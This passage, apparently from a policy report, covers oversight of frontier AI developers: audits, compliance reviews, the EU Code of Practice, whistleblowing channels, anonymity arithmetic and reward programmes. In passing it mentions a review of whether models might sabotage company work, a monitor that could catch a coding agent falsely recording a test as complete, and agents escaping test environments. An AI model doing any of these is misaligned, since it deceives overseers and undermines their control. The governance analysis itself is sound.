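Staffing involves a similar compromise. In-house auditors know the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may not trust them, and an auditor recruited from the safety team might have to check a safeguard she had designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows less about how the company works, needs access to its secrets and may hope to sell it consulting as well. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs and controls what each one sees. A company can also change its approach as it grows. The British online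 bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

The last choice is how often to audit. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, or about three between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but the interviews and document requests would take safety staff away from their work, so Gomez and colleagues reserve them for the riskiest areas and the aftermath of serious incidents. A rapid review of one urgent problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases. Software could check logs and access controls continuously, but someone would have to audit the software.

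Yearly governance audits may be too infrequent for AI companies. One argument for them is that governance changes slowly, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July.

### What an outside reviewer checks

A third-party compliance review is narrower than most internal audits because it checks only whether the company has kept the promises in its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues explain that someone must first turn those promises into controls a reviewer can check. Suppose a company promises to keep its safety case (the written argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. A reviewer could check whether two named employees monitor it, whether the company reviews possible threats every quarter, and whether staff meet to discuss the case after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of these controls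 and reports any that are missing.

The big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews but have little expertise in frontier AI, while evaluation organisations such as METR have the opposite problem. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that the two work together. Either kind of reviewer has a reason to be lenient, because a dissatisfied client can hire someone else next time.

Reviews can vary widely in rigour. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts and board minutes, the company announces that a review took place, and no release has to wait for the result. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also sees technical evidence and returns every year. The company sends detailed findings to government bodies and other important outsiders, and delays certain work until it complies in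 key areas.

People learn little from hearing that a company has been reviewed unless they know what the reviewer saw. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. They want auditors to have deep access to private information and to examine safety decisions and internal use of models as well as public products.

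### Why employees may hold back

Employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But Homewood and colleagues expect some employees to censor themselves, since they may fear retaliation or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Those who have signed confidentiality agreements may worry that talking to a reviewer would break them. A review could also help prove negligence in court if it shows that the company knew about a danger and did nothing.

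Shared rewards can also encourage silence. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they all stand to gain. Staff paid in equity all stand to gain from a successful release.

Proposals for internal audits and outside compliance reviews include anonymous surveys, private interviews and strong protection for whistleblowers. Managers should also explain exactly what confidentiality agreements allow, which costs almost nothing and can happen before the first interview. Another proposal is to pay bonuses for compliance and penalise breaches. This could give teams another reason to hide breaches, since they would lose money if a reviewer found one.

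### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) asks the developers that sign it to assign four responsibilities for severe risks:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives in charge of research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, assesses the risks and monitors how the company manages them. This person must not also run research or product development.
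- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate, with help from an internal audit function or its equivalent and from outsiders where appropriate.

Apart from board oversight, these are the three lines under other names. However, the Code does not strictly require an internal audit function. A company that follows the whole list is presumed to have met this part of the Code, but it may organise itself differently, and the general rule includes internal auditors only "if available". Boards must also monitor whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power.

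Each signatory must assess its own safety framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing or staff are not following it. The assessment must include every known departure from the framework and the reasons for it. If more departures are likely, the company must plan how to prevent them. The company must also give the EU's AI Office its complete framework and any updates within five business days, but the rule on these notifications does not mention the assessment. The AI Office can ask for evidence of the company's key decisions about risk, provided it knows which decisions to ask about.

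The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that signing the Code is voluntary and that following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed the safety chapter by January 2026, according to Kodama and Chen. Meta had declined to sign and must show that it complies in some other way.

### Which developers have auditors or reviews

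There is little public evidence of internal audit at frontier developers. None seemed to have an internal audit function when Schuett revised his paper in 2024, though he warned that some might have one under another name or had not disclosed it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about developers' governance or compliance with their own frameworks. Outside checks mostly concerned particular models or information security. For example, OpenAI described independent assessments of its security controls in May 2026.

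Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed by May 2025 to commission outside compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. Anthropic also aims to have independent experts review its Risk Reports. Such a review tests whether the company's argument about risk is sound, and its conclusion could be the same even if staff had broken several internal rules. METR carried out an early review of this kind in 2025, on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. Gomez and colleagues note that METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

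The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord with President Trump promised to use external auditors. It is unclear whether any of them has since set up an internal audit function or completed a full compliance review.

California law could give promises of outside review some legal force. It requires the largest developers to describe in their binding frameworks how they work with third parties. If a developer included a yearly compliance review in its framework, skipping the review would be a violation. The same promise in another document might not be enforceable. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from it.

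### Telling the board or telling the state

An auditor who reports only to the board does less than Braithwaite required of the compliance director, who has a duty to report to the regulator. If auditors found that managers had released three models without a promised test, the directors could decide that the test was unimportant. The auditors would have done their job, but the regulator would not learn that the test was skipped.

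Defenders of internal audit can reply that a well-informed board may solve the problem itself. Auditors would give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, a source of information outside the chief executive's control. This would help if executives were hiding something from the directors, but not if the directors agreed with them, perhaps because the company needed the revenue from a new model.

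Sending every audit finding to the government would close this gap, but Homewood and colleagues warn that companies might censor themselves if detailed reports went to bodies close to a regulator. Drug companies similarly told the FDA that their quality units would become less frank. Braithwaite's compromise could work here too. Auditors would keep routine findings private and notify the regulator only if the board failed to correct a serious breach by a fixed deadline.

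Even with that duty, auditors could not replace a compliance director. They mostly examine past work, often once a year, so the regulator might not hear of a breach until long after the public had started using the model. A compliance director who follows each release could report management's refusal the same day. Auditors are better placed to catch a director who stays silent, because they can compare the compliance unit's files with the notices it sent to the regulator. They could do this every year, even if no offence had come to light, but the regulator would learn of a missing notice only if the auditors also had a duty to report it.

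## How a company reporting channel works and how anonymity fails

An employee who finds a breach can usually report it inside the company without giving her name. The outcome depends on who reads the report and who decides what to do about it. Her anonymity depends largely on how many colleagues knew the same fact, so even a secure hotline may not hide her in a small team.

### From intake to outcome

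OpenAI describes its channel in more detail than any other frontier developer. Suppose one of its testers learns that managers released a model although its final biological weapons test had stopped halfway. Under the Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) revised in January, a report of misconduct goes through seven stages:

1. The tester goes to her manager, the compliance team, human resources or the legal department. She can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports and lets the company ask her questions without learning who she is.
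2. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
3. After checking for conflicts of interest, the company assigns an investigator, typically from compliance, employee relations or security.
4. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke the law or a company policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome" and any discipline.
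6. OpenAI sends the tester an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and tells her when it has resolved the matter.
7. After some kinds of complaint, including complaints of retaliation, someone may contact her 30 to 45 days later to ask whether she has suffered for speaking up.

OpenAI may also tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations, but it doesn't promise to.

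The tester's report might never enter this process, because OpenAI handles "AI safety concerns" separately. It treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but lists non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. For these concerns, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team can then close the matter or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

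If executives knew the test was unfinished and released the model anyway, the compliance team could conclude that the right people had made an informed decision. The tester might hear only that the review was over. In the same situation, Braithwaite's compliance director would have to tell the regulator.

OpenAI has reason to keep the separate route, because researchers often disagree about whether a model is safe enough, and formally investigating every disagreement would treat honest judgements as suspected misconduct. But whether a test finished is a question of fact that an investigator could answer from the logs.

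### Who controls the inquiry

Company lawyers have a conflict of interest when they receive these reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team in 2025, which would also have to defend the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a German non-profit that advises people inside AI companies, makes the same criticism. Its *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) quotes a warning from the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, that company lawyers must act in the company's interest and have no obligation to pass a complaint to the government.

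Lawyers may also claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, over the records of an inquiry. If the company later dismissed the tester, she might be unable to use those records to show why. OpenAI has not promised not to claim privilege in this way. Its January revision gave the compliance team the central role. AIWI welcomed that change but could not tell how independent the team is from the lawyers, human resources and executives.

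The inquiry can also fail if the accused person can influence it. The "appropriate manager" in OpenAI's fifth stage might be the tester's own superior, who wanted the release. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a report, but AIWI found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders and no right of appeal.

Meta is developing a channel for AI risks in which every report eventually reaches its Chief AI Officer, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). If that officer had pushed for a release, a complaint about it would reach the person with the most reason to bury it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may likewise receive complaints about releases that the officer approved.

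An employee may not be able to enforce a company's promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that company policies create rights enforceable in court only if they say so explicitly, and American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss staff at will. A manager could also retaliate long after OpenAI's check at 30 to 45 days, by cutting the tester's equity grant at the yearly pay review. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, thinks companies should watch for retaliation for at least 12 months, but it found none that had committed to this.

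### Five companies compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have published whistleblowing policies. For the other companies, most information comes from codes of conduct and answers to Future of Life Institute surveys. The table combines these sources.

| Company | Who may report | What counts | Who receives or investigates reports | Reports to authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and others who work for it, with more groups in the EU | Breaches of law or company policy, and AI safety concerns | Compliance, employee relations, legal or security staff | Explained, with a list of agencies |
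| Anthropic | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover other matters | Responsible Scaling Officer, with other routes for complaints about the officer | Explained, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Google | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners and suppliers | Breaches of law or its safety framework, other safety concerns, and misleading statements about AI | Board members, compliance, legal, human resources or an outside party | Protected, according to Google; full policy not public |
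| Meta | Full policy not public | Breaches of its code of conduct; AI channel in development | Planned AI channel: governance staff, Chief AI Officer, and Director of Alignment and Risk | Full policy not public |
| xAI | Employees | Breaches of law | Legal, human resources or a manager | Protected for reports to a regulator, according to xAI; policy not public |

Whether the channel covered the tester's concern would depend on the company. xAI's would cover a skipped test only if skipping it broke the law. It might, because California has made large developers' frameworks binding, but the channel probably wouldn't cover a danger that the framework overlooked. Anthropic's published policy covers a skipped test that the Responsible Scaling Policy required, but an employee who discovered fraud would have to consult a policy that the public can't see.

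OpenAI's policy is unusually clear about reporting outside the company. Staff can contact authorities without telling OpenAI first, and the policy links to the California attorney general's whistleblower page. In a separate announcement, OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

In a 2025 survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all chose the answer that their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Such answers are hard to check. AIWI read OpenAI's full policy a few months later and still found the compliance team's independence unclear.

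### The campaign for publication

AIWI launched a campaign in Washington on 30 July 2025 to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), more than 30 organisations and experts supported it, including Transparency International and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. OpenAI was then the only frontier developer with a public policy (OpenAI, 2024), which it had released after a scandal over its non-disparagement agreements.

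The campaign also asked for evidence that the channels work, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous and how many whistleblowers later left the company. AIWI's *AI Companies* argues that whistleblowing policies contain no trade secrets and that other industries already publish this material. It cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

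One company reacted by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to tell Transformer which one. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) praised the company for publishing it without a scandal or regulatory pressure, and for promising to monitor whether staff follow it. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and judged that the new version at least partly met eight.

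It is hard to know how much of this the campaign achieved, because OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising its policy when the recommendations arrived, and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The Information suggested that OpenAI's update could pressure other companies, but by June 2026 Google, Meta and xAI had still not published full policies. No company had begun publishing regular figures on reports and outcomes.

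### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, such as whether it protects people who help a whistleblower. Each item gets 0 to 10 points, with 0 if the Institute finds no information. The items fall into five groups: reporting channels, protections, investigations, management of the system, and rules specific to AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores.

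The table shows the first 2025 edition by the Future of Life Institute (2025), its December edition and the latest one.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In July 2025 the Institute also scored ISO 37002, the international standard for whistleblowing systems, at 8.35. Every company is well below that.

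A rising score may mean only that a company has told the Future of Life Institute more. Google's score more than tripled in 2025, although it had not published its policy, because the December edition took account of its detailed survey answers, which the Institute summarised. Meta's score more than doubled in 2026 after it answered the survey, and AI procedures still in development apparently contributed to the rise. xAI did not answer in 2026, so the Institute used its earlier replies. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept its policy private because the policy applied only to its own employees.

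Some scores look wrong. OpenAI received 10 for anonymous two-way reporting in December 2025 and 0 in July 2026, although its January policy describes such a system. If it had received 10 again, its overall score would be 5.6, level with Google. Google received 0 for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it had told the Institute that it does this. The order of the top three companies therefore means little. The zeros that all five companies share are more informative, since none has shown that it tracks how well its channel works or that an outsider certifies it.

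### Anonymity in a small team

OpenAI says it cannot use technical data from the Integrity Line to identify an anonymous reporter. But the content of a report can still identify them. For example, if an investigator starts asking about an unfinished weapons test, managers can list the people who knew about it.

Suppose that eight people knew, and that a manager is sure one of them made the report. With no other information, the chance that any particular person did so is 1 in 8, or 12.5 percent. Now suppose that one of the eight had openly objected to the release, and the manager thinks this person is five times likelier to report than each of the others. The objector gets a weight of 5 and the seven colleagues get a weight of 1 each, so the chance that the objector made the report is

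5 / (5 + 7) = 5/12,

or about 42 percent. The chance for each colleague falls to 1 in 12, or about 8 percent.

Company records can narrow the list further. If access logs show that only the objector and two colleagues opened the test file, the objector's share rises to 5/7, or 71 percent.

With eight possible reporters, a manager who punishes the objector would punish the wrong person seven times out of twelve. People who object openly therefore risk punishment even if they never file a report. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions first, which is often the quickest way to fix a problem. But an employee who does so and later uses the anonymous line will already be the main suspect.

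Even showing interest in the rules can attract attention. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training. Another person in AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures.

An investigator can make the person who reported a concern harder to identify by hiding what prompted the inquiry. For example, she could request the test files for the last six releases instead of one, or ask her questions during a routine audit. This takes longer, so there may not be enough time for it when the danger is urgent.

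### Holding a report until someone else files

*Information Escrows* (2012), by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes another remedy. An employee gives her report to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed until a second person reports the same matter. The intermediary then releases both reports. One of the paper's main examples is sexual harassment, where a victim may be willing to come forward only if she knows she is not the first.

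At an AI company, the tester could deposit her report about the unfinished test, and managers would learn of it only if a colleague filed a matching one. The company would then have two accounts to compare, and managers would find it harder to dismiss her as a lone troublemaker.

However, an escrow does not make the reporters harder to identify once their reports come out. If two of eight equally likely people have filed, the chance that any particular person is one of them is 2 in 8, twice as high as before. An open objector fares worse. There are 7 possible pairs that include the objector and 21 that do not. If each pair with the objector is five times as likely as a pair without, the chance that the objector is one of the two reporters is

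(7 × 5) / (7 × 5 + 21) = 35/56,

or 62.5 percent. The protection comes from having an ally, which may be worth more to the objector than a lower chance of discovery.

The larger drawback is delay. If each of the tester's seven colleagues has an independent 10 percent chance of filing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 percent. Nearly half of the first reports would stay sealed, unknown to investigators. With only two colleagues, the chance of a second report drops to 19 percent.

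Waiting for a match is particularly dangerous when a company is about to release a model. The intermediary could let a reporter set a date on which her report goes out even without a match, but she would then lose the benefit of reporting alongside others. If the company's own lawyers ran the escrow, the conflict of interest at intake would return, because they could read the first report while it was supposed to be sealed.

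### Random false alarms

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel study a manager who threatens to punish a subordinate whenever an investigation begins. If investigations begin only after a report, the manager can tell from an investigation that the subordinate reported. The organisation can weaken the threat by sometimes investigating without a report.

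Random alarms can protect someone even if she is the only person who knew. Suppose that one engineer supervised the weapons test, and that a computer regularly asks her whether managers skipped any part of it. She answers yes with a probability of 10 percent. The computer turns every yes into an alarm, but also turns 10 percent of her other answers into alarms at random. Out of 100 answers, there would on average be 10 real reports and 90 silences, and 9 of the silences would become false alarms. The chance that an alarm comes from a real report is therefore

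10 / (10 + 9) = 53 percent.

Without the false alarms, her manager could be certain that she had reported. With them, he would be wrong almost half the time if he assumed so, and she can truthfully tell him that the computer raises alarms by itself.

This protection makes more work for investigators, who have to open 19 inquiries instead of 10. At one week each, that is nine extra weeks, and the people they question may have done nothing wrong. Investigators must also handle every alarm in the same way, because asking more pointed questions about a real report could reveal it to a manager. For the same reason, the engineer can't safely attach a detailed account, so investigators start with much less information than an ordinary report would give them.

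Serious breaches may be much rarer than in this example. If the engineer answers yes only 1 percent of the time, 1,000 answers would produce 10 real reports and 99 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real. A company could bring that share back to about half by reducing the rate of false alarms to 1 percent. But it would have to guess how often people want to report before seeing any reports.

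Larger teams also need a lower rate of random changes. If a company asks eight people and a computer randomly changes 10 percent of the answers, a team with nothing to report would still produce at least one alarm 57 percent of the time. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 10 percent, the computer would have to change only about 1.3 percent of answers. Each person would then have less cover, because an alarm linked to her name would probably be real.

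### When AI agents do the work

As AI agents take over more tasks, fewer employees may know about any particular breach. If agents run the weapons test and only two people supervise them, one who had openly objected would draw 5/6 of the suspicion (83 percent), up from 5/12. An escrow would release nothing unless both supervisors reported. Random alarms would still give some protection to a supervisor who reported alone, but they would burden investigators as much as before.

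Automated monitoring might reveal some breaches even if no person reports them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI system reviews the work of its standard internal coding agents and alerts staff to possible violations of security or compliance policies. The system might detect that an agent falsely recorded a test as complete. But if executives had approved the false record, the alert would go to people who work for them.

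The same monitoring could expose a whistleblower. OpenAI's system has access to the agents' full conversation histories, including employees' messages to them. If the tester asked an agent to collect the logs of the unfinished test, the request could set off an alert before she filed her report.

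## Evidence from other industries on whistleblower channels and rewards

Because AI companies publish no regular figures on internal reports, the evidence on whether reporting channels work comes from other industries. American listed companies have had to run internal channels since 2002, and the US government pays people who expose certain kinds of fraud. Researchers have used records from these channels and reward programs to study who reports, what harm they suffer for it and whether rewards make a difference.

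### Hotline records

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million reports to the hotlines of more than 1,000 listed companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems. Companies with more reports later had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were lower.

The two researchers reported the size of the link in an earlier draft, which they summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. If the greater use caused the difference, a company that would otherwise have paid $10 million in settlements would pay about $8 million.

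The hotline may not have been the cause, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Consistent with this, the draft found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less. Stubben and Welch couldn't read the text of the reports, so they couldn't identify any particular lawsuit that a report had prevented.

Most hotline reports had little to do with danger to the public. About 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8 percent concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7 percent concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines. An AI company's hotline could likewise receive many reports but none about a skipped safety test.

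Welch reports in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag* that managers were 48 percent more likely to confirm a secondhand report than one from a direct witness. He suggests that witnesses may be too afraid to come forward, or that people pass on what they have heard only when it sounds serious. At an AI company, someone who hears about an unfinished weapons test from a colleague could therefore be a valuable source, and would be harder to identify than the few people who ran the test.

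### Who exposes fraud

Hotline records leave out frauds that were discovered in other ways. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with shareholder lawsuits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. After removing weak cases, they had 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004. They searched the news coverage, about 800 articles per case, to identify the person or organisation that first revealed each one.

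Employees exposed 17 percent of the frauds, journalists and industry-specific regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7 percent. Dyck and his co-authors explain that employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outside investigators have to search for it.

The figure for employees may be too low, because an employee may have secretly tipped off a journalist who seemed to have discovered a fraud. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody discovered and those that a board stopped before the public heard of them, including any that the board learned of through an internal channel.

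### How often companies retaliate

Dyck and colleagues also found evidence of retaliation. Among employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. But this group was small, and the figure represents 14 of only 17 people.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The Act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. More than a third of employee whistleblowers in these lawsuits said that the company had fired them. About 16 percent reported harassment, 10 percent threats and 6 percent demotion. Only 21 percent of the cases involved no retaliation.

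These figures probably overstate the risk for an average person who reports a concern. They come from the whistleblowers' own court papers, and an employee whose manager thanked her and fixed the problem would have little reason to sue. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk for everyone who speaks up.

To measure the longer-term cost, Dey and colleagues used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar coworkers at the same companies. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3 to 8.6 percent lower, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap remained ten years after the lawsuit. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so they could have missed a large pay cut if the person did not move. According to their summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, the losses fell mainly on rank-and-file staff, and managers who blew the whistle did not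 seem to lose much.

Among 89 whistleblowers whose later jobs the researchers could trace online, the average person found work within about a year, and 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the old one. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, which would make these results too favourable.

Fear of losing their jobs appears to keep employees from reporting problems. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which reduced the financial harm of being fired. Employees then sent more workplace safety complaints to the regulator, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints had merit. The effect was strongest at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor relations between managers and staff.

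Legal protection has a more mixed record. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the protections in the 2002 law led more employees to expose fraud. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that bans on retaliatory dismissal made workplaces safer only if employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. Legal remedies can also take years. In October 2024 the workplace safety agency OSHA announced that a judge had ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate and compensate two employees who had lost their jobs after raising safety concerns in 2017.

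### The insider's decision

An employee deciding whether to report can weigh the expected benefit against the expected loss. In a simple version, she reports if

*p* × (*G* + *R*) > *r* × *L*.

Here *p* is the chance that her report leads to action, and *G* is the good she expects the action to do, measured by the money she would give up to bring it about. *R* is any reward, *r* is the chance of retaliation, and *L* is what she would lose from it.

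Take a tester at an AI company who knows about a skipped weapons test. These numbers are only an illustration. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the regulator will act, and she would give up $300,000 to have the model withdrawn. She sees a 30 percent chance of dismissal, which would cost her $500,000 in pay and shares. Without a reward, the two sides are

0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000 and 0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000,

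so she stays silent. A reward of $600,000 would raise the left side to $180,000 and she would report. She would also report without any reward if the chance of dismissal fell below 12 percent, or if the chance of action rose above 50 percent.

The chance that a report leads to action may be the easiest of these factors to neglect. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know that a regulator accepts tips, or doubt that it will investigate them. A regulator could change that without paying whistleblowers, by publicising what it did with earlier reports.

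Sussek points out that employees will not report if the expected loss is more than they can bear. A tester whose visa depends on her job might stay silent even if her expected gain from reporting exceeded her expected loss.

### How the SEC pays whistleblowers

Congress created the best-known American reward programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to cover violations of securities law, such as lying to investors. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays the whistleblower between 10 and 30 percent of the money it collects.

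If the SEC collects $10 million, the award is between $1 million and $3 million. The SEC normally pays the full 30 percent when it expects that to be $5 million or less, so an honest and prompt whistleblower would probably receive $3 million. It can pay less to someone who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In fiscal 2025 it reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. One whistleblower who had helped an investigation received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

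Totals vary greatly from year to year. The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Whistleblower Network News, and those for the year that ended in September 2026 come from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
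| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The averages are misleading because a few people receive most of the money. Whistleblower Network News calculated partway through fiscal 2026 that three people had received nearly 90 percent of the $88 million awarded by then. Many claimants get nothing, and the SEC turned down 275 in fiscal 2025. An employee deciding whether to report cannot know how much she will receive, if anything.

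### Better information or weaker hotlines

Supporters of whistleblower rewards argue that they bring out evidence that would otherwise stay hidden. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. In healthcare, the government pays many of the bills and a whistleblower can often claim a reward. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between industries, though fraud might also be easier for healthcare staff to see.

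For a stronger test, Dey and colleagues used three appeals court decisions that made False Claims Act lawsuits more rewarding in some parts of the United States, and compared those areas with the rest of the country. Whistleblowers in the affected areas filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average case 36.5 percent longer and joined a slightly larger share of cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, both shares should have fallen.

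Rewards may also prevent fraud. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, a researcher named Lee studied state laws that reward whistleblowers. After these laws exposed companies to whistleblower lawsuits, accounting fraud became less likely at those companies, and their audit fees tended to fall by 5 percent. Lee used models that estimate the probability of fraud from a company's accounts, because undiscovered fraud can't be observed.

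Business groups object that an employee who can win millions from the government has less reason to tell her employer first. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap awards at 10 percent for anyone who sued without first using the company's internal reporting system. On a $10 million recovery, that would cut the largest possible award from $3 million to $1 million. The cap would encourage internal reporting, but it would also press staff to alert managers who might hide the evidence.

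Some evidence suggests that government rewards draw reports away from companies' internal channels. Stubben and Welch found that accounting complaints made up a smaller share of hotline reports after Congress created the SEC's rewards in 2010. However, an increase in complaints about other subjects would also have reduced that share.

Dey and colleagues found that after the court decisions raised the rewards, whistleblowers were no less likely to have complained inside the company before suing. The researchers could not see complaints that never led to a lawsuit, so hotline use might still have fallen among employees who did not sue. Supporters of rewards also often cite an SEC finding that about three-quarters of award recipients had first raised the matter inside their company. That figure covers only people whose reports succeeded, and the SEC did not include it in its report for fiscal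 2025.

To protect companies' internal channels, the SEC can raise the award of a whistleblower who reported internally, but it doesn't require internal reporting. This seems better than penalizing people who skip that step, because an employee who distrusts her managers can still go straight to the government.

A reward programme can also attract many poor tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Casey and Niblett argue in *Noise Reduction* that the False Claims Act can screen out weak claims better than a programme in which an agency sorts the tips. Bringing a lawsuit requires a stronger case than filling in a form. An AI regulator with only a few technical experts could miss an important tip among thousands of poor ones.

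### Reports that allege no crime

Aviation has a channel for reporting hazards and mistakes that may involve no crime. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their instructions on approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. On 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

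The FAA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and arranged for NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to run it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send NASA reports of what went wrong. NASA removes identifying details, then warns the industry about hazards. The FAA does not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. The reporter receives no money, but can avoid losing a licence.

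It is hard to say how many crashes the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or just that people have become more willing to report. The system also works best when people report their own honest mistakes. A manager who deliberately released an untested AI model would be unlikely to report it through such a system.

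An AI version of aviation's incident reporting system could collect near misses, such as an agent that briefly escaped a test environment. But removing names from reports would do much less to hide who filed them, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while thousands of crews fly similar aircraft.

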